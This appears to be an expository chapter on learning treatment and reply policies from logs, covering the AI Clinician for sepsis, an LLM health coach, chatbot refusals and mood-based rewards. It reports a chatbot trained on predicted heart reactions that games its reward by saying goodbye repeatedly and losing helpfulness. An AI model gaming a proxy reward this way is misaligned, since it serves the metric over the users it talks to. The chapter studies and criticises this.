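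Q-learning can choose the wrong rule when the assumption fails. In the version of the worked example where unrecorded bad news affects chatting directly, heavy use in week 2 still improves everyone's score by 1 point. But in the recorded data, heavy users score between 1.3 and 1.5 points worse than light users with the same history. Q-learning would therefore select heavy use in week 1 and light use in week 2 for everyone. People who followed that rule would end up 1 point worse off, on average, than if they had used the chatbot heavily in both weeks.

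## Learning from logs: sepsis treatment and an LLM health coach

In the worked example, we could see that Q-learning had picked the wrong rule because we knew the true effect of heavy use. Researchers who learn a rule from real records don't know the true effects, so they can't check the rule this way.

Sepsis is a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow blood vessels to raise blood pressure, but they disagree widely about the doses. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, used reinforcement learning to look for better doses in detailed hospital records of past treatment decisions.

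### The AI Clinician

The researchers developed their system on 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital, then tested it on 79,073 admissions to other American units.

| Part of the problem | Choice |
|---|---|
| Data | 48 variables per patient, in four-hour steps over up to 72 hours |
| State | One of 750 clusters of patients with similar measurements |
| Action | One of 25 combinations of five fluid doses and five vasopressor doses |
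| Reward | +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days, −100 if not |
| Logging policy | Whatever the doctors did |

The system counted how often patients moved from one cluster to another after each combination of doses, ignoring moves that occurred fewer than five times. It then calculated which doses gave the best expected survival in each cluster. The calculation assumes a Markov decision process, so a patient's earlier history matters only through their current cluster.

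The researchers evaluated the AI Clinician's policy using weighted importance sampling, which divides by the total weight instead of the number of patients. In the test units, where they had to use deaths in hospital as the outcome, the policy had a median estimated value of 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors. It recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Death rates were lowest among patients whose doctors gave the recommended doses.

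The estimate looks much less believable when converted to a death rate. The researchers discounted the reward by 1% per step, and stays in the Boston data averaged about 14 steps. If stays were similar in the test units, the doctors' 56.9 corresponds to a death rate of about 17%, close to the actual 16.4%. The AI Clinician's 84.5 corresponds to between 1% and 2%. For that to be right, better doses of two treatments would have to prevent about nine in ten deaths.

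### Sicker patients get more treatment

A few months earlier, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) had described several ways such estimates can go wrong. Three of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote it, and the examples came from sepsis patients in the same Boston database.

Doctors give the sickest patients the most treatment, and many of those patients die anyway. If a model doesn't fully account for severity, the treatment can appear to cause the deaths. Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for very sick patients. Almost none of these patients had gone untreated, so the records contained little evidence that minimal treatment was a bad idea.

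Severity also undermines the finding that patients did best when their doses matched the recommendations. When Gottesman and colleagues plotted death rates against the gap between recommended and actual doses, they got a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at zero, which seemed to favour their learned policy. But a policy of random doses and a policy of never treating anyone produced similar curves. If the recommendation is always zero, the gap equals the actual dose, and patients on large doses were sicker to begin with. Most possible recommendations were so small compared with the largest doses that they barely changed the curve.

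### Few patients match the policy

Gottesman and colleagues also checked how many patients contributed to their estimate. Of 3,855 patients in the test data, an average of 25 had received exactly the treatments that the learned policy recommended. Those patients stayed for an average of 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients, because doctors have fewer chances to depart from the policy during a short stay. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

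By one of their weighted estimates, never treating anyone was the best policy. The only patients whose care matched this policy were those whose doctors had seen no need for fluids or vasopressors.

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter (2019) raised the same problem and pointed out that a policy of no drugs usually scored better than the doctors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that this comparison is unfair because the no-drug policy's score comes only from the healthiest patients. They argued that the same bias could not explain the AI Clinician's score, since the system recommends more vasopressors than doctors give.

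That answers the simplest version of the objection, but patients who match a more active policy can still be unusual, for example by having short stays. The reply also reports that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors chose the recommended doses more than 5% of the time. This is weak reassurance, because a choice that doctors make 5% of the time multiplies a patient's weight by about 20 at that step.

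### Effective sample size

In the worked example, unequal weights reduced the effective sample size (the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares) from 220 people to about 143. A few very large weights can reduce it far more. The table shows the effective sample size for 100 patients, first when every weight is 1 and then when some weights are larger.

| Weights | Effective sample size |
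|---|---|
| 100 patients with a weight of 1 | 100 |
| 95 with a weight of 1, and 5 with a weight of 20 | 18 |
| 99 with a weight of 1, and 1 with a weight of 100 | 4 |

In the last row, one patient has just over half the total weight. If that patient dies, the estimated death rate is at least 50%, whatever happens to the other 99.

The AI Clinician's developers avoided weights of exactly zero by having the policy choose the recommended doses 99% of the time and something else the other 1%. Every patient then gets some weight, but the effective sample size barely increases. If the 1% is split evenly among the other 24 options, a single mismatch makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than a match on an equally common choice would, so the estimate still depends almost entirely on the patients with the fewest mismatches.

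The effective sample size can be small even without long stays. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied 44,894 Korean stroke patients with two decisions each and six drug options. The effective sample size for importance sampling was 0.21% of the total, or about 94 patients. Rhee therefore relied on fitted Q-evaluation, which uses a model to predict outcomes under the new policy and so depends on that model being right.

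### Different clusters, different advice

A policy learned from clusters can also depend heavily on the random starting point used to form them. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 clusters, learned a policy, and repeated the process four times from different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%.

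Clustering can also turn a recorded confounder into an unrecorded one. Suppose a cluster contains some patients with failing kidneys and some with healthy ones. Doctors can adjust the fluids for each patient's kidney function, but the learning system's only input is the patient's cluster.

The AI Clinician's developers built 500 versions with different clusters and kept the one with the best lower confidence limit. When they then varied the clusters used to describe the doctors' behaviour, the AI Clinician's 95% interval was entirely above the doctors' in 66.4% of cases and overlapped it in the rest. Keeping the best of 500 also favours versions that scored well by chance, although testing the winner on other hospitals' patients helps guard against this.

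### What has happened since 2018

In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues described the system as "nowhere near ready as a medical device". The team has since worked on safety and prospective tests. According to the University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician*, researchers compared how often the system and human doctors would break safety rules set by intensive care experts, then retrained the system with a penalty for each breach.

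The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a plan to run the AI Clinician in "shadow mode" at two NHS trusts, without showing its recommendations to the doctors on duty. MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of a trial registration, describes a follow-up study that would run the system in real time at the bedside in four London units. The study would test whether the system worked technically and whether doctors agreed with it, in preparation for a large randomised trial. The researchers planned to finish the bedside study in June 2023, but AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2* lists its status as unknown, with no update since February 2023. There are no known results from the bedside study and no known randomised trial of the AI Clinician.

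Some randomised evidence bears on one part of its advice, giving less fluid. The largest trial of this approach in early septic shock ended early because it was unlikely to show a benefit, and it found no reduction in deaths. The trial didn't tailor doses to each patient, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from doing so, but it makes a nine-tenths reduction in deaths even harder to believe.

For *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management* (2024), Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues interviewed a small number of London intensive care staff. The staff were cautious about the AI Clinician's advice and preferred suggestions that agreed with their own views. If doctors follow a system only when they already agree with it, the system can't improve survival much, however good its policy is.

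A study of a related system shows how a good average score can hide poor advice for some patients. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) used weighted importance sampling to evaluate the system's recommendations on 6,928 patients. The system scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors overall (95% interval 1.22 to 4.61). Among patients with abnormal results in several organ systems, it scored 2.98 points lower than the doctors, though the interval included zero (−6.24 to 1.38).

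The researchers then gave complex written cases to 228 critical care physicians and had a panel of experts rate the possible treatments. Physicians without advice chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time. Always following the system's single recommendation would have achieved 31.8%, but physicians who saw that recommendation achieved 56.3%, because they often improved on poor advice. The improvement over no advice was not statistically significant. Off-policy evaluation couldn't have predicted this pattern, since it estimates what would happen if physicians always followed the recommendations.

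Trials of other systems are somewhat encouraging. Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, found ten randomised trials with about 100,000 patients. Eight showed improvements in care delivery, such as earlier recognition of deterioration, and two showed fewer deaths. Those two tested a sepsis prediction model and an early-warning system, which identify patients in danger but leave the treatment to doctors.

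### A health coach judged from its own logs

*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) applied off-policy evaluation to a chatbot. The coach used a large language model to discuss data that users uploaded from Apple Health. Seven students used it in 23 sessions and rated 280 of its 350 replies from one to five stars.

For each reply, the coach could search the web, run code (to draw a chart, for instance), send an email or use no tool, and it could answer concisely or in detail. The researchers left the language model unchanged and compared rules for making these two choices. Tool use scored +1 if it worked and −1 if it failed, and the researchers combined this with users' ratings and a small score for things like speed and clarity.

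To weight the replies, they needed the probability of each choice, which the system hadn't recorded. They estimated these probabilities by training one classifier to predict the tool and another to predict the style from features of the conversation and the user. They then multiplied the two predicted probabilities, which assumes the choices were unrelated once those features were known.

To measure calibration error, they then grouped replies by predicted probability, compared each group's average prediction with how often the coach made that choice, and averaged the gaps. The error was 0.050 for style and 0.157 for tools, or about 5 and 16 percentage points. If a tool's true probability was 20%, a reply that used it should get a weight of 5. A prediction 15.7 points too high would lower the weight to 2.8, and one 15.7 points too low would raise it to 23.

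Good calibration wouldn't be enough to remove confounding either. If the coach searched the web in 30% of replies, a classifier that always predicted 30% would have no calibration error, but weights based on it wouldn't adjust for any confounders. The features also leave out much of the language model's input. Someone who asks for a complicated chart is more likely to get the code tool and perhaps also more likely to be disappointed, much as sicker patients get more drugs and are more likely to die.

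The researchers used weighted importance sampling for the tool and engagement scores. For ratings, they used a doubly robust estimator that also adjusted for which replies users rated. They capped weights at 50, which affected at most one reply, but don't report an effective sample size.

Always using a tool had the highest combined score, at 0.304 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524), compared with 0.044 for never using one (−0.045 to 0.198). The intervals overlap, and the ranking depends on how the researchers combined the scores. Always using a tool did slightly worse than never using one on ratings and worse on the unweighted total of the tool and engagement scores. It scored higher only after the researchers gave tool results more weight for users with high health literacy (skill at finding and using health information).

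They also split users by health literacy and by self-efficacy (confidence in handling problems). The table shows the estimated change from always using a tool instead of never using one, with satisfaction in standard deviations.

| Health literacy | Self-efficacy | Tool and engagement score | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | +0.575 | −0.107 |
| High | Low | +0.595 | +0.525 |
| Low | Low | +0.165 | −0.431 |
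| Low | High | −0.315 | −1.436 |

Ozolcer and Bae conclude that a policy with the best average can harm particular groups. That is possible, and reporting results by group is good practice. But with seven students in four groups, at least one group had at most one member. The −1.436 may come from one or two students who disliked waiting for charts.

The researchers treated each reply as a separate decision and say they "do not claim unbiased long-horizon policy value". Their estimates cover what happens at one reply, given the conversation so far. If slow tools in the first few replies tire users out, later ratings will be lower, but this method doesn't count that drop as an effect of the earlier tools. Average ratings did fall, from 4.36 in the first five turns to 4.12 after the fifteenth, though there could be many reasons. Evaluating whole conversations would include such effects, but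 it would leave only 23 histories of about 15 replies each, and probably none would match a fixed policy throughout.

### Bounds on hidden confounding

When a confounder is missing from the logs, researchers can still calculate how much it could bias their estimates. They assume a maximum strength for it and work out the best and worst results consistent with the data.

Suppose a chatbot's logs cover 1,000 people with the same recorded history. Half got a gentle reply and half got a brisk one. A week later, 40% of the gentle-reply group and 50% of the brisk-reply group were in low mood, so gentle replies seem to reduce the share of people in low mood by 10 percentage points. Now suppose something missing from the logs could have multiplied or divided anyone's odds of a gentle reply by up to $\Lambda$.

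| Maximum strength, $\Lambda$ | Possible effect of gentle replies on low mood, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden confounding) | −10 |
| 1.2 | −17.5 to −1.8 |
| 1.5 | −25 to +8.3 |
| 2 | −32.5 to +17.5 |

The upper limit for $\Lambda=1.5$ assumes that the people who got brisk replies were more prone to low mood. If they had received gentle replies, up to 1.5 × 40% = 60% of them might have been in low mood, so gentle replies to everyone could have left as many as 50% in low mood. By the same reasoning, brisk replies to everyone could have left as few as 41.7% in low mood. The upper limit is the difference, 8.3 points in favour of brisk replies.

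The apparent benefit could be zero once $\Lambda$ reaches 1.25, so the developer needs to judge whether a hidden cause that strong is likely. Comparing it with known causes helps. If leaving last week's mood out of the model typically changes the predicted odds by a factor of 2, 1.25 is a modest amount of confounding, and the developer shouldn't rely on the estimate.

A range from −25 to +8.3 means that the developer can't tell from the logs alone which reply is better, not that the two work equally well. If neither reply is likely to do serious harm, the developer could assign them at random for a few weeks. If one of them might be dangerous, the bad end of its range matters more than the middle, and a cautious developer would keep the current policy until better evidence was available.

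Repeated decisions widen the range quickly. If a hidden cause can change the odds by a factor of 1.25 at each decision, a person's overall weight could be off by a factor of up to about 9 after ten decisions. Bounds for long conversations are therefore often too wide to be useful unless researchers also assume that the hidden cause acts only once or twice.

A popular shortcut is the E-value, the smallest risk ratio that a hidden confounder would need to have with both the treatment and the outcome to fully explain a result. For the drop from 50% to 40%, the E-value is about 1.8.

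Rhee's stroke study shows how an E-value can give false reassurance. In one version, a learned drug policy seemed to beat the doctors by 0.0101 on the reward scale, with an E-value of 18.37. The reward was based mainly on patients' disability after three months, which depends heavily on stroke severity. When Rhee subtracted the outcomes predicted from patients' condition at the start, the gain fell to 0.0025 and was no longer significant.

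Subtracting such a prediction changes both policies' true values by the same amount, so a method that had adjusted properly for severity should have given nearly the same gain. The drop in the gain suggests that the method hadn't. The E-value didn't reveal this because it concerns unrecorded confounders, and severity was in the records. Rhee also calculated the E-value from the gain divided by its standard error, so it partly reflects the estimate's precision and would tend to rise with more patients even if the gain stayed the same.

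### Proxies and negative controls

Sometimes researchers can't measure a confounder but can measure things related to it. For example, a doctor may raise a dose because a patient looks very ill, without writing down why. But the records may show how often nurses checked the patient, and may include a blood test that was taken before the dose but came back too late to influence it. Both are proxies, or imperfect signs, of how ill the patient was.

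Adjusting for one proxy usually removes only part of the bias. Suppose the dose has no effect on a later illness score, which equals the hidden severity. Severity has a variance of 1. The dose, the blood result and the number of checks each equal severity plus independent random noise with a variance of 1. In a regression with no adjustment, each extra unit of dose appears to raise the illness score by 0.5. Adjusting for the blood result reduces this to 0.33.

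With both proxies, the researcher can get the right answer. They first predict the blood result from the dose and the number of checks, then regress the illness score on the dose and that predicted result, which gives an effect of zero for the dose. In effect, they use the second proxy to estimate how noisy the first one is.

This requires strong assumptions. The dose must not affect the blood result, and the checks must not affect the patient's health except through the dose. The second condition could easily fail, since frequent checks may save lives in other ways. Both proxies must also reflect the same hidden cause, and several separate causes would need more proxies.

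Negative controls require less, but they mostly only detect bias. A negative control is a comparison whose true effect must be zero. For example, a dose can't change a blood sample taken before it. If patients on higher doses had worse earlier samples than other patients with the same recorded history, the doctors were probably responding to something the researchers hadn't adjusted for. In a chatbot study, researchers could set aside a sleep measurement from the night before and check whether the next day's chatting seems to affect it.

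A failed check usually doesn't show how large the bias in the main result is. Passing the check doesn't rule out bias, because a negative control can reveal only the hidden causes that affect it. If Ruth's quarrel with her sister kept her awake but she learned the next morning that she had lost her job, the previous night's sleep could reveal confounding by the quarrel but not by the job loss.

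## Building a mood reward from chatbot deployment logs

Checks like the sleep measurement are necessary because researchers rarely know why people chatted when they did. A chatbot's operator can more easily study replies. It could try to work out which replies leave people in a better mood weeks later, then train a model to give more replies like those.

### A hypothetical pipeline

I have found no published system that does all of this, so the following pipeline is hypothetical, although most of its parts exist. Suppose Ruth tells the chatbot at midnight about the quarrel with her sister.

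1. Before writing a reply, the software chooses a coarse action. It can either suggest that Ruth contact a friend or keep consoling her.
2. It makes this choice at random, with a 25% chance of suggesting a friend, and logs that probability along with Ruth's history.
3. Four weeks later, the operator asks Ruth to fill in the PHQ-9.
4. The operator uses many people's scores to estimate the blip. Here that is the effect of suggesting a friend instead of consoling at that moment, if the current chatbot handles everything afterwards.
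5. Training rewards whichever option the estimate favours in each kind of situation.

For step 4, let $A$ be 1 if the chatbot suggested a friend and 0 if it consoled, $b$ the logged probability of suggesting a friend, and $Y$ the later PHQ-9 score. Two models, $\hat m_1$ and $\hat m_0$, predict the score after each option from the history $H$. A doubly robust method gives each decision a rough estimate:

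$$\hat\varphi=\hat m_1(H)-\hat m_0(H)+\frac{A\,(Y-\hat m_1(H))}{b}-\frac{(1-A)\,(Y-\hat m_0(H))}{1-b}$$

The estimated blip is the average of these over many similar situations. Because the operator knows $b$ exactly, the average is right in large samples even if the mood predictions are poor.

A single estimate is too noisy to be of much use. Suppose the models predict a score of 11 after suggesting a friend and 12 after consoling. If the chatbot suggested a friend and Ruth scored 9, her estimate is −9. If it consoled someone with the same history who scored 6, that person's estimate is +7. If both options were equally likely and the leftover variation in scores had a standard deviation of 4 points, the operator would need about 50,000 decisions with a completed questionnaire to have an 80% chance of detecting a blip of 0.1 points. Doing that separately for 20 kinds of situation would take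 a million such decisions. If only 5% of people completed the questionnaire, the chatbot would have to make 20 million decisions to get that many.

Health researchers already run trials with a similar structure. *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (2019) describes micro-randomised trials, in which an app randomises each person's treatment hundreds or thousands of times. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2020) explains how to analyse them, using the activity app HeartSteps as an example. These methods usually measure an outcome soon after each decision. Qian (2025), in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, extends them to a single outcome measured at the end of the trial, so Qian's estimand is the closest existing match for the pipeline's blip.

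### Why replies are easier to study than usage

The strongest argument for the pipeline is that sequential exchangeability can hold by design for replies, even though it easily fails for usage. The software chooses each reply using only the logged context and a random number generator. Ruth's job loss can therefore affect the reply only if she has mentioned it, in which case the log contains it.

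Ordinary chatbots already have some of this randomness, because language models usually sample their words. In *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, Weisenthal (2025) likens developers' experiments with different replies to randomised medical trials, and notes that developers can experiment more freely than doctors because the stakes in most chats are lower. Developers have less of this freedom when the user is in distress, because the stakes are higher.

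### The effect of a refusal

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used the randomness in whether a chatbot refuses a request to measure how people react to refusals. The data came from two large public collections of chats with 15 models, most of them from 2023 and 2024. In one case, GPT-4 Turbo received the same word-for-word request for a TV episode about hypnosis ten times, refusing nine times and complying once.

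The outcome was whether the user sent another message. The logs didn't record the probability of a refusal, so Kireyev estimated it from the request's text and risk score, then applied a doubly robust method. Some models appeared in two sets of chats, which gave 19 combinations of model and users. Thirteen had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of those, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

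Adjustment changed the estimates a lot for some models. With Koala-13b, people were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the adjusted difference was only about 3 points. People who send risky requests tend to leave early whatever the reply, so the raw difference included departures that refusals didn't cause.

In one estimate, by contrast, a refusal seemed to raise continuation by 8.2 points (95% interval −5.9 to 22.2) among GPT-3.5 Turbo users who sent risky requests. When Kireyev excluded pairs of chats from the same internet address, the estimate fell to +1.9 (−3.5 to 7.3). Part of that drop may have other causes, since the second estimate uses matching and the new pairs were less alike. But 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the request, so an operator who rewarded further messages would have counted many users' frustrated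 attempts to get round the refusal as successes.

Repeat users also make the results look more precise than they are. For the GPT-3.5 Turbo estimate, accounting for them made the standard error 6.55 times larger. A mood study would have the same problem. If the chatbot suggested that Ruth call a friend, she might open a new chat and ask for sympathy again. If the operator then treated the two chats as two people, her one PHQ-9 score would count as two independent results.

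### Coarse actions

The options have to be coarse because whole replies almost never repeat. If a model writes 100 words and each has a 50% chance of being chosen, the chance of that exact reply is about 1 in 10³⁰. Its weight would be far too large to use, and no other user would have received the same reply.

"Suggest a friend" could describe either a kind nudge or a brush-off. The estimate therefore applies to the mix of suggestions the current model writes, and may not apply after an update. Training could make this problem worse by changing how the model words its suggestions.

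The operator could also let the model write freely and classify the reply afterwards. To estimate the probability of a suggestion, the operator would regenerate the reply 200 times from the same saved context and count how many replies contain that suggestion. This works well for common options. But if the true probability is 2%, the estimate will often fall anywhere from 1% to 3%, giving a weight between 100 and 33.

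When someone mentions suicide, for example, the context may determine even the coarse action, in which case positivity fails. Kireyev came close to this problem with Llama-2-13b-chat, which refused 68% of risky requests. For nearly half of those requests, the estimated probability of refusal was above 90%, which left too little variation for a precise estimate. For a mood reward, the evidence would probably be weakest for the people in most distress.

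### Routing and memory

The argument from chance works only if the log includes everything that changed the odds. In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) give the example of a router that sends harder questions to a larger model. The larger model can then look worse than the smaller one only because it got harder questions.

A router could distort the comparison between the two options for consoling Ruth in the same way. Suppose 1,000 people send similar messages, and a hidden classifier flags 500 of them as distressed based on earlier chats. With consolation, the flagged people would later score 14 and the others 8. Suggesting a friend instead would lower everyone's score by 1 point. The router leads the chatbot to suggest a friend to 70% of the flagged people and 30% of the rest. Those who got the suggestion then average 11.2 points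 and those who got consolation average 9.8, so the suggestion looks 1.4 points worse than consolation when it is actually 1 point better.

If the operator logs the probabilities the system used, 70% and 30%, weighting recovers the true benefit of 1 point. If an analyst instead reconstructs the probabilities later from the visible messages, everyone is assigned 50% and the error remains. Ozolcer and Bae faced this risk with their health coach.

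*LLM-Driven Treatment Effect Estimation Under Inference Time Text Confounding* (Ma, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related problem in medicine, where a developer may have full patient records when estimating a treatment's effect, but the finished chatbot receives only what a patient types. The researchers show that estimates based on the text alone are biased if the text leaves out a confounder. They instead estimate the effects from the full records first, then learn how those effects relate to written descriptions. A chatbot operator could similarly use routing and memory data to estimate blips, even if the trained model will receive only the conversation.

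### Who returns and who answers

How often Ruth opens the chatbot determines how many software decisions she adds to the data. Someone who chats 200 times in a month contributes 200 times as many decisions as someone who chats once, so the average blip mostly describes heavy users. The operator also has to measure mood on a fixed date. If the questionnaire appeared whenever Ruth next opened the app, a reply that kept her away for a month would also delay the measurement.

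Missing answers are a worse problem, because a model could score well by losing its unhappiest users. Suppose two models each have 1,000 users. With the old model, 400 users end the month with a PHQ-9 score of 16 and 600 with a score of 6, and half of each group answers the questionnaire. The new model gives unhappy users curt replies. They end the month with a score of 18 instead of 16, and only 10% of them answer.

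| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Unhappy users who answer | 200 | 40 |
| Other users who answer | 300 | 300 |
| Average among those who answer | 10.0 | 7.4 |
| True average of all users | 10.0 | 10.8 |

The new model has lowered people's mood by 0.8 points on average but appears to have raised it by 2.6. If the log records who was unhappy before they left, the operator can recover the correct average by giving each of the 40 a weight of 10. But the log can't show who got worse after their last conversation, so contacting people outside the app, including those who have stopped using it, would help more than any weighting.

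Current methods for learning from logs don't solve this problem. In *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) turn users' follow-up messages into rules for better replies and filter out feedback that looks unreliable. They also discard every session in which the user wrote nothing after the first reply. That is reasonable for improving a news summary, because silence doesn't show what to fix, but in a mood study it would drop everyone who gave up after the first reply.

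### Training on hearts

Meta has trained a chatbot on users' reactions and tested it on the public. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used Love reactions, the heart emojis that users can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a Love reaction. They then trained versions of Llama 3 on this reward combined with rewards for helpfulness and safety, varying how much the predicted Love reactions counted.

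They randomly assigned users to one of three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The evidence for the 9.7% increase is weak. Han and colleagues randomised users but treated every prompt as independent. If accounting for repeat users widened the standard error by even a tenth, the 9.7% increase would no longer be significant. The 28% increase would still be significant with a standard error almost three times as large.

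Besides the gains, the training had side effects. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who hadn't finished talking. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% with the lower weight and 16% with the higher one, and safety scores fell too. The reward model also tended to penalise refusals, even appropriate ones.

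People often give a heart at the end of a conversation that went well, which is also when a chatbot says goodbye. Replies containing "bye" were therefore twice as likely as average to get a heart. The good conversation is a common cause of the goodbye and the heart, but the training process rewarded the goodbye itself.

The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot the following week. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of replies with hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of continued use. The researchers adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but cheerful or enthusiastic people may both give hearts and come back. Even if the link were causal, it would show only that hearts keep people using the product. The live test showed that training on hearts produces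 more hearts, but it did not measure whether people like Ruth felt better a month later.

### What optimisation does to a biased estimate

A biased estimate in a published study gives readers one wrong number, but a training process compares many options and moves towards those with the highest estimates, which are often the ones whose estimates the bias inflates most.

Suppose the developer in the two-week example wants to encourage whichever pattern of use leads to the lowest depression score, and relies on the raw averages to choose it.

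| Pattern of use | Raw average | True average if everyone did it |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy, then heavy | 12.8 | 10.2 |
| Heavy, then light | 9.1 | 11.2 |
| Light, then heavy | 13.9 | 11.8 |
| Light, then light | 10.2 | 12.8 |

Heavy use in week 2 looks worse in the raw averages because low mood leads to it. Based on these averages, the developer would choose heavy use followed by light use and expect an average of 9.1. The actual average would be 11.2, a point worse than with heavy use in both weeks, which ranks third in the raw data.

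Errors in the estimated effects get easier to exploit as the number of options grows. Suppose 1,000 styles of reply are equally good, but the estimated effect of each is wrong by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The style with the highest estimate will then seem almost 1 point better than average. More data won't fix errors caused by confounding. Similarly, Frauen and colleagues point out that when automated judges favour long answers, collecting more of their scores can't show what users would have preferred.

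A common way to train on logs is to imitate past replies, giving more weight to those that earned higher rewards. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) applies this method to conversations in which a model answers questions or asks for clarification, and describes the quality of the logged data as critical. If the reward were users' raw mood a month later, the model would learn least from conversations with people who needed help.

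Training also makes the model behave differently from the one that produced the logs. Once it suggests contacting a friend in 99% of cases, the operator gets little new evidence about consolation, and the old evidence describes what happened when the earlier model handled the rest of the month. The operator would have to change the model in small steps and re-estimate the blips after each one.

### Simulated users

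Real mood scores are scarce and slow to collect, so a developer might ask a language model to play Ruth and report how she feels after each kind of reply. This looks like a perfectly controlled experiment because both simulated Ruths start with the same description.

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, argue that a test on users simulated by a language model is closer to an observational study than to an experiment. The model uses everything in the conversation to infer details that its instructions leave out. If a health coach uses technical language, for example, the model may start to play a serious athlete. With a more casual coach, the same starting description may turn into someone less active, so the two coaches are tested on different simulated people.

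The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested for this with negative controls. They gave simulated users different leading statements, or had them talk to an assistant that was either positive or negative about a book or film. Then they asked the users about things the conversation could not have changed, such as race and citizenship. The answers often differed between the two conditions, which means the simulated population had changed.

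Specifying more details in advance often reduced the problem, but the effect depended on which details were specified. In the survey experiment, adding region, income, education and marital status initially made the differences larger for several models. Adding answers to questions closely related to the topic usually made them smaller. One model, GPT-OSS-20B, showed little improvement in the conversations about books and films.

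In the text that models learn from, people who receive long consolation are often very sad, which could bias a simulation of mood. A simulated Ruth might become sadder when the chatbot consoles her, because the model treats the consolation as evidence that she was already sad. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) also replaces weighting with simulation, by learning to generate what would happen under a new policy. If a developer used that approach for a mood reward, the simulator would have to imitate users and could have the same bias.

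### The case for trying anyway

Training chatbots on users' approval in the moment has well-known faults. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that companies should offer at least one opt-in mode that they optimise for long-term well-being. Their example is someone who keeps asking whether a romantic interest's mixed signals mean anything. "They're probably just busy" is a fine answer once, but repeating it for weeks can delay an honest look at the situation, and ratings of single replies don't capture that harm.

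One proposal is to ask volunteers days or weeks later how they are doing. Developers would use the answers for evaluation first, and for training only after validating them. That order seems right to me, because a mistake in an evaluation does less damage than the same mistake in a reward.

Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that follow-ups are noisy and raise privacy concerns, but argue that companies already optimise for engagement, which also affects people's lives and gets less scrutiny. They address concerns about paternalism by letting users choose the chatbot's role and overrule it. They also argue that product design alone is not enough, because warnings and menus would keep working against a model trained to please users.

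Their account of the training is less convincing. To deal with the long delay, they suggest training a model to predict from the first part of a conversation how it will turn out, and using the predictions as a more frequent reward. But a conversation that begins with a job loss will probably turn out worse whatever the chatbot says. Unless the developer separates the effect of the reply from the effect of the user's situation, the reward will again favour replies to people who would have been fine anyway.

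Frauen and colleagues add what that proposal lacks by treating choices in developing language models as treatments and asking whether the data can identify their effects before asking how to estimate them. They say that how to identify effects is still an unsolved problem when the action is a piece of text, since each option may appear in only a few contexts.

Mood is also narrower than well-being. Anderson and colleagues point out that discomfort can be part of something good for a person. If the chatbot persuades Ruth to have a difficult talk with her sister, her PHQ-9 score might worsen for two weeks even if the talk improves her life for years.

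### Reward, comparison or alarm

An operator could use an estimate of later mood as a reward for each reply, as a way to compare versions of a model, or as an alarm. Deliberate randomisation would help with all three uses.

| Use | What the estimate has to get right | What to randomise |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for each reply | The effect of each option in each kind of situation | The option, whenever both are acceptable |
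| Comparison of versions | The average difference between two versions | Which version each person gets |
| Alarm | Whether people have started doing worse than expected | A small group who stay on the old version |

A mood reward for individual replies is the most demanding kind to build. Whenever clinicians consider both options acceptable, the operator could give each at least a 20% chance, so that no weight exceeds 5. This would make the probabilities known and ensure that replies vary, but it wouldn't fix the missing questionnaires or reduce the enormous sample needed. The operator also shouldn't randomize replies during crises, when one option may be dangerous. Because training strongly exploits small errors in a reward, I doubt that this one is worth attempting yet.

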